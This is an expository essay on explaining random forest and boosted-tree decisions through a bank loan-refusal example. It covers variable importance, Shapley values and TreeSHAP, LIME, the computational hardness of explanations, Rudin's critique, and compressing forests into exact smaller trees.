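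One can also look for the most typical tree, the one with the smallest average distance from the others. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) describes a distance based on which features the trees use. A feature gets 1 point if the question at the top of the tree uses it, ½ for each question that uses it one level down, ¼ for each at the level below, and so on. Its score is the total divided by the depth of the tree. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their feature scores.

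In the three-tree forest, late bills score 0.5 in the first tree and the ratio of loan to income scores 0.25. In the second tree, years with the employer score 0.5 and income scores 0.25. This assumes that the first tree tests late bills first and the second tests years with the employer first. In the third tree, the size of the loan scores 0.5, and income and years with the employer score 0.25 each. The average distance from the other two trees is then about 0.66 for the first tree, 0.47 for the second and 0.50 for the third, so the second is the most representative. It doesn't use late bills, although the applicant would have got the loan without her late bills.

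The measure also ignores thresholds, so a question about incomes below €1,000 counts the same as one about incomes above €5,000. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) uses a distance that takes thresholds into account, sorts the trees into groups and shows one representative of each. This seems better suited to a forest whose trees fall into a few distinct types, but the procedure for growing the trees doesn't ensure that they will.

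In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared the most representative tree with eleven other ways of summarising a forest. In their simulated classification problems, the variables this tree used matched the forest's most closely. They still describe it as a "highly compressed view", and warn that it can be deep and that some of its questions may concern variables that are pure noise. Averaging over 500 trees dilutes the effect of such questions, but someone reading a single tree can't recognise them.

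Another approach is to find the past borrowers the forest treats as similar to the applicant, by counting how often each ends up in the same leaf as her. In forests that average their trees' predictions, each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the applicant's leaf. The forest's prediction is therefore exactly a weighted average of past outcomes, as the formulas in Revelas and colleagues show. If an earlier borrower shares a leaf with the applicant in 200 of the 500 trees, and each of those leaves contains 20 borrowers, that borrower's outcome makes up 200/500 × 1/20, or 2%, of her prediction. Software can also use the similarities to pick out typical cases, called prototypes in the package manual by Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*. An officer might find the records of the twenty most similar borrowers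 useful. But the similarities don't show which features made the borrowers similar, the weight may be spread thinly over hundreds of people, and the bank could hardly show their files to the applicant.

One can also divide a prediction among the features by following the paths through the trees. At the top of a tree, the predicted risk is the default rate of all borrowers in it. Each question leads to a smaller group with a different rate, and one can credit the change to the feature in the question. The changes add up exactly to the difference between the starting rate and the rate in the leaf, and averaging them over all the trees gives one contribution per feature.

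However, the credit each feature gets depends on the order of the questions. In the earlier example of salaried and self-employed borrowers, the default rate was 20% overall and 20% for each type of employment, but 30% for the self-employed who repaid monthly. If a tree begins with employment, the rate stays at 20% after the first question and rises to 30% after the second, so the repayment schedule gets all ten points of the credit. If another tree begins with the schedule, employment gets all ten. Both trees put the applicant in the same group with the same prediction. Averaging over many trees will probably split the credit between the two features, but in proportions that depend on how often each came first. Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory, address this by averaging the credit over all possible orders.

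### Variable importance

The best-known summary ranks the features by how much the whole forest depends on them. To measure the importance of late bills, Breiman's procedure takes the records left out of each tree's training and shuffles the late-bills values among the borrowers. It then runs the records through the trees again and measures how much the error rises.

Looking into a forest is sometimes very informative. Breiman grew a forest to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US Congress by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error, while no other issue stood out. He then trained a forest on that issue alone, and it was wrong 4.3% of the time, about the same as with all 16, so the full forest was unnecessary.

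In a set of diabetes records, the second of the eight features ranked as by far the most important, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. A forest that used only the second feature had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding the eighth feature lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the sixth instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to the eighth feature carrying some of the same information as the second. A high rank therefore shows that the forest uses a feature, but not that a forest built without it would be much less accurate.

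Shuffling can also understate a feature's importance. If rent is always a quarter of income and the trees use each about equally often, shuffling income leaves the rent column intact, so many trees still predict well. Both features then look less important than either would on its own. Shuffling also creates borrowers who could not exist, such as someone who earns €900 a month and pays €1,500 in rent, and the forest's predictions for them are weak evidence of how it treats real people.

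Another common measure adds up how much the questions about each feature helped separate defaulters from the rest during training. It needs no shuffling, but it favours features with many different values. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that, when trees are grown in the usual way, such features offer more places to split and so more chances to find a good split by luck. A column of customer numbers could therefore rank above a useful yes-or-no feature.

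Both measures give a single number for all borrowers together. They don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, or whether it mattered for the woman who wants €8,000.

### Boosted trees

In a random forest, each tree is at least a complete predictor, if a poor one. The trees in a boosted model like Rotterdam's are not. The program begins by predicting the same risk for everyone, usually the overall rate. It works out how far this prediction is from each person's actual outcome, grows a small tree to predict those differences, and adds the tree's output, or a fraction of it, to the prediction. Then it computes the differences that remain and grows the next tree to predict them. (For yes-or-no outcomes, programs usually do the adding on a transformed scale.)

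Suppose that after the first tree, a bank's model predicts a 50% risk of default for borrowers who paid more than one bill late and 10% for everyone else. Half of the late payers have been with their employer for more than five years, and they default 40% of the time. The other half default 60% of the time. The second tree corrects the predictions by subtracting ten percentage points for the first half, adding ten for the second, and leaving everyone else unchanged.

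Someone who read only the second tree would conclude that late payers with long service are the safest borrowers. Their real risk is 40%, against 10% for people who pay on time. The second tree correctly describes the errors of the first, not the risk itself. Likewise, tree 300 describes the errors of the 299 before it, and a reader would need to know what those 299 trees add up to in order to make sense of it, which is what the reader was trying to find out.

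AdaBoost, an older boosting method, gives more weight to the records that the latest trees got wrong, instead of fitting trees to leftover differences. The next tree then concentrates on those records. Breiman tested how mislabeled records affect this method by changing 5% of the labels at random. On the voting records from Congress, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 48.9%, while that of a random forest rose by 6.3%. On breast cancer records, the figures were 43.2% and 1.8%. His explanation was that the trees keep misclassifying cases with false labels, so AdaBoost keeps giving those cases more weight. A late tree in a bank's AdaBoost model might therefore reflect clerical errors in the loan records more than the reasons people default.

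## Can a single decision of a forest be explained correctly?

The woman who asked for €8,000 wants to know why she was refused. She doesn't need to understand the whole forest for that, and a correct answer could be far shorter than the forest. How hard it is to find one depends on what she counts as an explanation.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the bank's original tree has only two questions. It predicts default if an applicant paid more than one bill late and wants to borrow more than three times her monthly income. Otherwise it predicts repayment. For this applicant both answers are yes, so the tree predicts default.

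A *sufficient reason* is a set of her features that fixes the prediction whatever the values of the others. Here it consists of the late bills and the large loan, so a longer time with her employer would make no difference. The late bills alone are not a sufficient reason, because the tree would approve a late payer who asked for less. Her whole application is also a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so people usually look for the shortest.

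A *smallest change* reverses the prediction by altering as few features as possible. One feature is enough here, since the tree would approve her if she asked for a smaller loan or had fewer late bills. Of the two, she can change only the loan amount.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates three kinds of explanation with a journal that lets software reject papers. An editor might tell an author that having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points was enough for rejection, whatever the paper said. Or the editor might say that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. The editor could also say that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that cite none of the journal's articles. This last answer gives the share of cases with certain features that receive a certain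 decision. If the share is 100%, those features are a sufficient reason for the decision.

*Shapley values* divide a prediction among the features. The previous section credited each feature with the change in predicted risk when a tree asked about it, and the credit depended on the order of the questions. Shapley values average over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the features in a set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

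φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when we learn feature i after those in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the two-question tree, a prediction of default counts as 1 and a prediction of repayment as 0. Suppose 20% of the bank's borrowers have more than one late bill, half want a large loan, and the two are unrelated. If we know nothing about an applicant, the average prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It is 0.5 if we know only that she has more than one late bill, 0.2 if we know only that she wants a large loan, and 1 if we know both. Learning about the late bills first raises the prediction by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. Learning about them second raises it by 0.8, from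 0.2 to 1. The Shapley value of the late bills is the average of these two increases, 0.6. For the loan, the two increases are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The two Shapley values add up to 0.9, the difference between her prediction and the average one.

The late bills get twice as much credit as the large loan, although changing either would have reversed the decision. They get more because late payment is rarer among the bank's borrowers than large loans are. Shapley values therefore depend partly on the other borrowers, and this applicant's values would be different under the same tree at a bank where most people paid late.

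### How hard the answers are to find

Suppose the loan officer suspects that the late bills and the large loan are a sufficient reason for a refusal. In a single tree with 200 leaves, a program can check this quickly. The program follows the applicant's answer at each question about either of those two features and follows both branches at every other question. If every leaf it reaches predicts default, the reason is sufficient.

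In the forest of 500 trees, the program can do the same for each tree, but many of the trees will have some reachable leaf that predicts repayment. The program must then determine whether a single applicant could reach such leaves in half the trees at once. One leaf may require an income above €3,000 and another an income below €2,000, so the program has to look for compatible leaves. Three trees of 200 leaves each have 8 million combinations of leaves, which a computer can easily check. For 500 such trees, the number of combinations has 1,151 digits.

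A clever program can discard many combinations early. Complexity theory asks whether any program could avoid the search in every case. Bassan and colleagues compared a single tree with an ensemble whose trees vote, partly by collecting earlier results and partly by proving new ones:

| Question about a decision | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | coNP-complete |
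| Would changing at most d features reverse the decision? | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of cases with these features get the same decision? | fast | #P-complete |
| What is the Shapley value of this feature? | fast | #P-hard |

"Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model.

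NP contains the questions for which a "yes" is easy to check once someone has supplied the evidence. If a colleague claims that changing three particular features would get the applicant her loan, the officer can check the claim by running the altered application through the forest. Finding the three features may be much harder. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and the results in the table matter only if that belief is correct.

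For coNP, it is a "no" that is easy to check. A single applicant who fits the proposed reason and still gets the loan proves that the reason was not sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ is harder, because even a correct proposal is hard to check. Someone may suggest a short sufficient reason, but confirming that it is sufficient is itself a coNP-complete problem. #P is about counting all the cases of some kind instead of finding one, and most researchers believe it is harder still. ("Hard" without "complete" means at least as hard as everything in the class.)

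A single tree is not easy to explain in every respect. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding its shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. For a linear model this is fast, and is done by ranking the features by how strongly each pushes towards the decision and keeping the top ones until the others can no longer reverse it. But computing the share of cases that get the same decision is fast for a tree and #P-complete for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues therefore found that neither trees nor linear models were easier to explain overall, although both were easier than neural networks on most questions.

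Small trees don't make the shortest sufficient reason any easier to find, and according to Bassan and colleagues, the same holds for the other four questions. Suppose a forest has 250 small trees that each check one condition, such as "is salaried, or repays monthly, or has a guarantor", and 249 trees that always predict default. It approves only people who meet all 250 conditions. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but a feature that helps an applicant meet one can make another harder to meet. Determining whether anyone could meet them all is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. If nobody could, the forest refuses everyone, and no fact about the applicant is needed to explain her refusal. Every tree is easy to read, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

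Having fewer trees helps, because four of the five questions take only polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. But with k trees of m leaves, the running time grows roughly as mᵏ, like the number of combinations above. In the earlier variance example, ten trees achieved most of the benefit of 500, but ten trees of 200 leaves already have about 10²³ combinations. The remaining question, about the shortest sufficient reason, stays hard because it is hard even for one tree. With few trees, a program can at least quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if explanations matter, although shallow trees are the ones people can read.

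Combining even a few linear models can make a decision hard to explain. Suppose each yes-or-no feature has a weight. The first model votes yes if the weights of the features present add up to at least some total, and the second votes yes if they add up to at most that total. If a yes needs both votes, the weights have to add up to exactly that total. Deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to an exact total is another NP-complete problem, and no known method is fast in every case when the numbers have many digits. Two linear models are therefore enough to make it hard to check a sufficient reason or find a smallest change. According to the paper's summary, two suffice for every kind of explanation it studied, but its proof for the shortest sufficient reason uses five.

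A single neural network is already as hard to explain as a group of them, because several networks can be merged into one slightly larger network.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The table lists Shapley values for ensembles as #P-hard, but people routinely compute them for large forests with a method called TreeSHAP. This is possible because TreeSHAP usually explains the forest's *score*, such as the average of the trees' predicted risks or the share of trees that voted for default, here 62%. The hardness result concerns the final decision, which depends only on whether that share is above one half.

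Shapley values are easier to compute for a forest that averages its trees' outputs, because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts outputs. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that the Shapley values of such a forest are the averages of its trees' Shapley values. A program can therefore work on one tree at a time, without looking for compatible leaves.

Calculating Shapley values for a tree requires its average output when only some features are known. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a simple way to calculate this average. The program follows the applicant's answer at each question about a known feature. At any other question, it follows both branches and weights their outputs by the share of training records that went each way. Doing this for every set of features takes time proportional to the number of trees, times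 the leaves per tree, times 2 to the power of the number of features. With 500 trees, 200 leaves per tree and 30 features, this product is about 107 trillion.

TreeSHAP avoids most of this work. A path with ten questions involves at most ten features, so the other 20 don't matter for that path. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to all sets of the same size, so the program can keep a total for each size instead of treating every set separately. According to *Linear TreeShap* (2022), the original algorithm's time per tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth, while the paper's new algorithm replaces the square of the depth with the depth itself. For the bank's forest, the count falls from 107 trillion to about 10 million with the original algorithm, or 1 million with the newer one, ignoring constant factors.

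This shortcut fails when a forest decides by majority vote. Suppose two of a forest's three trees predict default for anyone with more than one late bill, and the third predicts default for anyone who earns less than €2,500. The third tree cannot change the majority, so income has a Shapley value of zero for the decision. But if half of all borrowers earn less than €2,500, a low income has a value of 0.5 in the third tree and about 0.17 in the average of the three. An officer who read the TreeSHAP values as reasons for a refusal would tell the applicant that her low income counted against her, although no income would have got her the loan.

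Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that this difference is general. The common versions of Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for trees with summed scores, but are computationally hard for ensembles that output a class. They are also hard for boosted trees when the output being explained is the final yes or no rather than the sum behind it.

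The versions differ in how they fill in the features we don't know. Suppose a model uses only income, and rent is always a quarter of income. The *conditional* version averages over borrowers who share the known features. Since knowing the rent reveals the income, rent gets half the credit although the model never uses it. The *interventional* version draws the unknown features from past borrowers without regard to the known ones. Rent then gets no credit, but the program has to run the model on people who could not exist, as with shuffling. The interventional version seems better for someone who wants to know what the model did with her application, and according to Marzouk and colleagues, TreeSHAP typically computes this version. They also report that computing the conditional version is NP-hard even for a single tree if the averages come from actual records. It is fast in the table only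 because Bassan and colleagues assumed that the features are unrelated.

### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

These results use computing time as a stand-in for how hard a model is to explain. Barceló and colleagues did not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, and it differs from how easily people can understand a model. A computer can quickly answer four of the five questions about a tree with 10,000 leaves, but nobody could understand the whole tree. The checklist of 21 warning signs from the previous section is a majority vote, and most questions about it are easy to answer by hand. For example, any 11 signs that an applicant has are a sufficient reason for refusing her.

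Hardness also describes the worst forests of a given type, so the bank's forest may be much easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues mention several groups that translate forests into logical formulas and find exact explanations with software built for satisfiability problems. This software often works well on problems that come up in practice. If the usual assumptions hold, Bassan and colleagues' theorems rule out only a program that is fast and exact for every forest.

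If the officer tells the applicant that a loan of €7,000 would have been approved, anyone with access to the model can confirm it in a fraction of a second. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked is harder, but she may not need to know that. A sufficient reason is also harder to verify, because it must hold for every possible applicant who shares her late bills and large loan. The judges in Luxembourg suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, and that kind of explanation is among the easiest to verify.

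### Approximate explanations

LIME is approximate by design. It makes altered copies of the application, perhaps a thousand, and runs each through the forest. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

Suppose the forest predicts a 30% risk for loans up to €7,200 and 70% for anything above. If the altered copies are spread evenly between €6,000 and €10,000 and all count equally, the best-fitting line rises by about 13 points per €1,000. According to this line, reducing the loan from €8,000 to €7,500 would lower the predicted risk by about six points, but the forest's prediction would not change. Reducing it to €7,000 would lower the forest's prediction by 40 points, about three times as much as the line implies. If the copies only ranged from €7,500 to €8,500, the line would be flat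 and the loan size would seem not to matter. Forests are made of steps like this one, so LIME's explanation can depend heavily on how widely the copies are spread.

Sampling can also approximate Shapley values. One simple method randomly chooses an order for the features and a past borrower. It then replaces the borrower's values with the applicant's, one at a time in that order, and records how the model's output changes at each step. The average change for each feature approaches its Shapley value as the program repeats this with new orders and borrowers. For a yes-or-no decision, each change is −1, 0 or 1, so after 10,000 repetitions the standard error is at most 0.01. The hardness of computing exact Shapley values is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds. But an error of 0.01 can change the ranking of features whose values are all small. Marzouk and colleagues also point out that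 KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, has no formal guarantee.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. In the two-question tree, the late bills had a Shapley value of 0.6 and the loan 0.3. A linear model in the style of LIME, fitted to the four possible combinations of answers with equal weight on each, gives both features a coefficient of 0.5. Shapley values take into account how common each feature is among the bank's borrowers, and this linear model doesn't. An applicant who received both explanations would reasonably wonder which of her features mattered more, and she couldn't settle the question by examining the tree.

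Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, note that explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drive a prediction. They propose testing an explanation by rebuilding the model's predictions from it. For each feature, their program averages the contributions that the method reported for cases with similar values of that feature, which gives a curve. To predict a new case, it adds up the values from these curves. They did this on 13 real data sets with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and compared the rebuilt predictions with the model's own on data that the explanation had not used.

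They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than always giving the model's average output. Shapley values scored 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence sets one feature to the same value for everybody and averages the model's predictions. LIME's score rose to 0.76 when the program could rescale each curve, so LIME had captured much of the pattern but understated the size of the effects.

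The test measures how much of the model a feature-by-feature description can reproduce, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that Shapley values are 80% correct. In the earlier example, salaried borrowers who repay monthly and self-employed borrowers who repay yearly default 10% of the time, and everyone else 30%. A self-employed applicant who repays monthly has a risk ten points above the average, and her Shapley values are five points for each feature. For a self-employed applicant who repays yearly, they are minus five points each. Both sets of values are exact. But averaged over all self-employed people, each feature contributes zero. The rebuilt predictor would give everyone a risk of 20% and score an R² of 0.

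An explanation can also be wrong even if its parts add up. Shapley values always sum to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but invented numbers can be chosen to do the same. Selbæk and Hammer therefore warn against a tempting version of their test that uses only the totals, because it would give invented contributions the same score as real ones.

Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether their own test and five established quality measures could detect the damage. Their test and two of the measures ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one in 96% to 98% of cases. A third measure, infidelity, ranked the intact explanation above one with shuffled values in only 35% of cases. The remaining two give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and they usually scored the damaged version higher. Explanations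 can also be misread because the standard LIME program stores some results twice, once with the signs reversed. During development, the researchers found that reading the more obvious copy reversed the direction of every effect.

### Rudin's objection

The best-known argument against using such methods for important decisions comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their case is in that 10%.

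Two models can reach the same predictions from different features, so a model that perfectly matches another's predictions may still explain them incorrectly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. She argued that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS uses race, without claiming to know that it doesn't.

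She also argued that an explanation adds a second model that can fail. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all assessments contain an error. An explanation of the score would reveal a mistyped input only if it mentioned that input. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds that when the model and the explanation disagree with common sense, it can be hard to tell which of the two is at fault.

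Some explanations can be correct without reproducing the whole forest, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. It assumes that an explanation replaces the model and gives a prediction for every case. LIME's linear model does this, at least near one applicant. A sufficient reason applies only to the applicants it covers, and it is exactly right about all of them. The statement "You would have got the loan if you had asked for €7,000" is also either true or false. However, Rudin's separate complaint that explanations often leave out too much applies even to correct ones. The complexity results also give her some support, since there is probably no quick way to guarantee a sufficient reason for every forest.

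Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model in the first place. Selbæk and Hammer compared the two approaches on the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, using a measure of performance called AUC. Pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, both at random. AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For instance, suppose a model gives two defaulters risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repayers risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. (The name stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of defaulters that the model catches against the share of repayers it wrongly flags.)

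AUC depends on who is in the data. If the bank added five applicants who would obviously repay, each with a risk of 0.05, the AUC would rise to 0.94 even though the model had not improved. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in fertility medicine where a reported AUC was inflated this way.

In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. A GAM, which adds up one learned curve per feature, reached 0.900 when fitted directly to the outcomes. The predictor rebuilt from Shapley values reached 0.895, and the one rebuilt from LIME reached 0.845. Selbæk and Hammer think this counts somewhat against Rudin, because a bank that keeps the black box and adds Shapley values gets higher accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown.

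This reading seems too generous. A GAM's curves are the model, so they explain its decisions exactly, while the curves from Shapley values reproduced the black boxes with an R² of only 0.80. In 1,000 random pairs, the black box ranks about 17 more correctly than the GAM. Selbæk and Hammer attribute that advantage to interactions between features, which no sum of separate curves can convey, so the explanation leaves out what would justify using the black box. They also estimate that correlated features lower their method's R² by only 1% to 2% on typical data. But on their real data, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised R² from 0.70 to 0.81, which suggests a larger loss.

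Their figures also leave the size of the accuracy gap uncertain. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, so the best one for each data set would probably do better. The GAM had no terms for pairs of features, and adding them might have closed some of the gap. None of the data sets concerned loans, because Selbæk and Hammer excluded the German credit records that Breiman had used. Their program converts categories into yes-or-no columns, after which more than 60% of the columns in the credit records had only two possible values, and a curve with two points shows little about the quality of an explanation.

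## Can a forest be replaced by one tree or a short list of rules?

A bank that finds its forest too hard to explain could try to replace it with a smaller model that makes the same decisions. The replacement is exact if it gives the same prediction as the forest for every possible combination of applicant features, including combinations that no real person will have. It is approximate if it agrees with the forest only for most of the people likely to apply.

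Skwerer and Zhang pointed out that there is always a single tree that makes exactly the same predictions as the forest. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) builds one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then runs through all the trees, so the leaf at its end can be labelled with their majority vote. But ten trees of eight leaves could produce about a billion leaves. Many of these would be redundant, so the useful question is how small an exact tree can be.

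### The smallest exact tree

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, gave a method for finding the smallest one. Their program lists every split point that the forest uses for each feature. The split points cut the range of each feature into intervals, and together these divide the space of possible applicants into boxes called cells. Everyone in a cell gives the same answer to every question in the forest, so everyone in it gets the same prediction. If there are p features and feature j has hⱼ split points, the number of cells is

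(h₁ + 1) × (h₂ + 1) × … × (hₚ + 1)

Ten features with nine split points each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, cells.

Suppose a forest has only three trees. One predicts default for anyone who paid more than one bill late, another for any loan above €7,200, and the last for any loan above €10,000. The one split point for late bills and the two for loan size create 2 × 3 = 6 cells. Most of the trees predict default in three of those cells.

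To find the shallowest equivalent tree, the program considers regions, which are larger boxes made of neighbouring cells. If the forest makes the same prediction throughout a region, one leaf is enough and the depth is zero. Otherwise the program tries each split point inside the region, works out the depth that each of the two parts needs, and keeps the best split:

depth(region) = min over all splits of [1 + max(depth(one part), depth(other part))]

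In the example, splitting first at €7,200 or at €10,000 leaves a part that needs two more questions, for a depth of three. Splitting first on late bills leaves two parts that need one more question each, for a depth of two. The resulting tree refuses late payers who want more than €7,200 and everyone else who wants more than €10,000. It has four leaves and is easier to read than the three trees it replaces.

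With ten features and nine split points each, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions, far too many to examine. The program saves work by storing the depth of every region it has solved. It also skips splits that cannot improve on the best one so far. It can identify some of these because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region containing it.

These savings can't always be enough, because the problem is NP-hard. Vidal and colleagues proved this with forests like the one in the previous section, which approves only people who meet 250 conditions. If nobody can meet all of a forest's conditions, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf that predicts default. Otherwise, the tree must have a leaf that predicts repayment. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. Even checking that a proposed tree agrees with a forest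 everywhere is NP-hard.

Sometimes the smallest exact tree is also enormous. The earlier checklist forest, which refuses anyone with at least 11 of 21 warning signs, has only 42 leaves. A single tree must check signs until it finds 11 that are present or 11 that are absent. It needs a separate refusal leaf for each of the 352,716 ways to have exactly 11 signs and, by the same reasoning, as many approval leaves, for a total of 705,432. Like a list of rules, a tree cannot count, so it repeats the same checks in hundreds of thousands of places.

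### What the exact trees contained

Vidal and colleagues tested their method on six data sets where a forest of ten trees predicted clearly better than one ordinary tree. The trees were at most three questions deep. The table gives averages over ten divisions of each data set into training and test records. Its exact trees are the shallowest possible.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
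|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 13 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 33 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

The exact trees have far fewer than a billion leaves, but on average they are still eleven times the size of the forests. When the program minimised the number of leaves instead of the depth, the average fell from 567 leaves to 227, but the paths became longer.

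Most of the extra leaves match no patient in the data. The breast cancer data contain 683 patients, so even if each had her own leaf, about 1,600 of the 2,279 leaves would be empty. The exact tree needs these leaves because it has to reproduce the forest's prediction for every combination of values, including absurd ones such as Vidal and colleagues' example of a pregnant man.

They therefore added a pruning step. Working upwards from the leaves, the program checks whether each question has at least one training record on each side. If one side is empty, the program deletes the question and keeps the branch that has records. Pruning reduced the average tree to 33 leaves, fewer than the ten small trees had in total, and to 16 if the program had first minimised the number of leaves.

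A pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, because a new patient can have a combination of values that no training record had. The tree then gives her the prediction of a neighbouring region, which may differ from the forest's. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, or about five more errors among the 683 patients. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose slightly, so pruning must have changed some predictions there too, and happened to correct more errors than it introduced.

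These results suggest that a forest's useful content can sometimes fit into a tree that a patient reader could follow. However, the forests were very small: the bank's forest, with 500 trees of 200 leaves, has about 2,000 times as many leaves as the average forest in this experiment. The small forests also seem to have been weaker than ordinary ones. A later experiment by another group that included Vidal used forests of 50 trees, also three questions deep, on the same six data sets. Their accuracy averaged about 0.829, compared with 0.804 for the ten-tree forests, and on the seeds data it was 0.886 instead of 0.790. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different test records and Vidal and colleagues had first sorted each numerical feature into ten ranges. But an exact copy of a weak forest is no more accurate than the forest, so the 0.804 is little evidence of how well a single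 tree could do against a strong forest.

The running time also grew exponentially with the number of features, though much less with the number of trees. Vidal and colleagues wrote a faster version that guarantees a tree that matches the forest exactly, but not the smallest such tree. Its trees had about 20% more leaves on average, and it took less than a minute on a data set with 130,000 records and 50 features. The program can therefore finish on larger data, but a person may still be unable to read the resulting tree.

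### Exact replacements for larger forests

The 50-tree forests come from *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024), which reduces a forest to fewer trees rather than to a single one. The method removes as many trees as it can and reweights the votes of the rest so that no prediction changes. One part of the program finds the smallest weighted set of trees that agrees with the original forest on a list of cases. Another part searches the whole feature space for a case on which the two disagree. If it finds one, it adds the case to the list and the program repeats both steps. When no such case exists, the smaller forest is guaranteed to match the original on every possible input.

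The method works very well when each tree has only one question. On the COMPAS data, it reduced a boosted ensemble of 1,000 such trees to 13 without changing any predictions. These records have 12 yes-or-no features, so only 12 different questions were possible and most of the trees were repeats. The FICO data have 17 yes-or-no features, and 18 trees were enough. Since no tree combines two features, a person could read either reduced ensemble as a table of points for each answer.

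Deeper trees repeat one another less, so fewer can be removed. In random forests of 200 trees with up to three questions on a path, an average of 59% of the trees, or about 118, had to stay. A forest of 118 trees is hardly easier to understand than one of 200.

*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) removed more trees than a stricter method by requiring the smaller forest to match the original's predictions only on plausible cases. Some of the cases that had forced the stricter method to keep trees were contradictory. One in the COMPAS data had both no prior offences and more than three. Another, in a set of census records, was a wife who had never married and who had 13.5 years of education but had not got beyond preschool.

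Their program uses the training records to score how unusual any combination of values is, and scores a separate set of records to choose a cut-off. Suppose the bank sets aside 99 borrowers and wants to cover 95% of future applicants. The cut-off is the 95th lowest of the 99 scores. A new applicant from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so her score is at or below the cut-off with a probability of at least 95%. The smaller ensemble is guaranteed to agree with the original for everyone at or below the cut-off. The 95% figure may no longer hold if the bank starts to attract a different kind of applicant.

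On 12 data sets, with 30 boosted trees of depth two, the program removed an average of 45% of the trees when it had to cover 95% of cases. When it had to cover only 20%, it removed 68%, and the smaller ensemble still agreed with the original on 99.2% of test cases. With trees of depth five, however, the program removed only 34% at the 20% setting, and no more than 1% on six of the 12 data sets. Yajima and Matsui suggest that the leaves of deeper trees cover smaller regions, so more trees are needed somewhere. The paths in the bank's forest are about ten questions long, so this method would probably remove very few of its trees.

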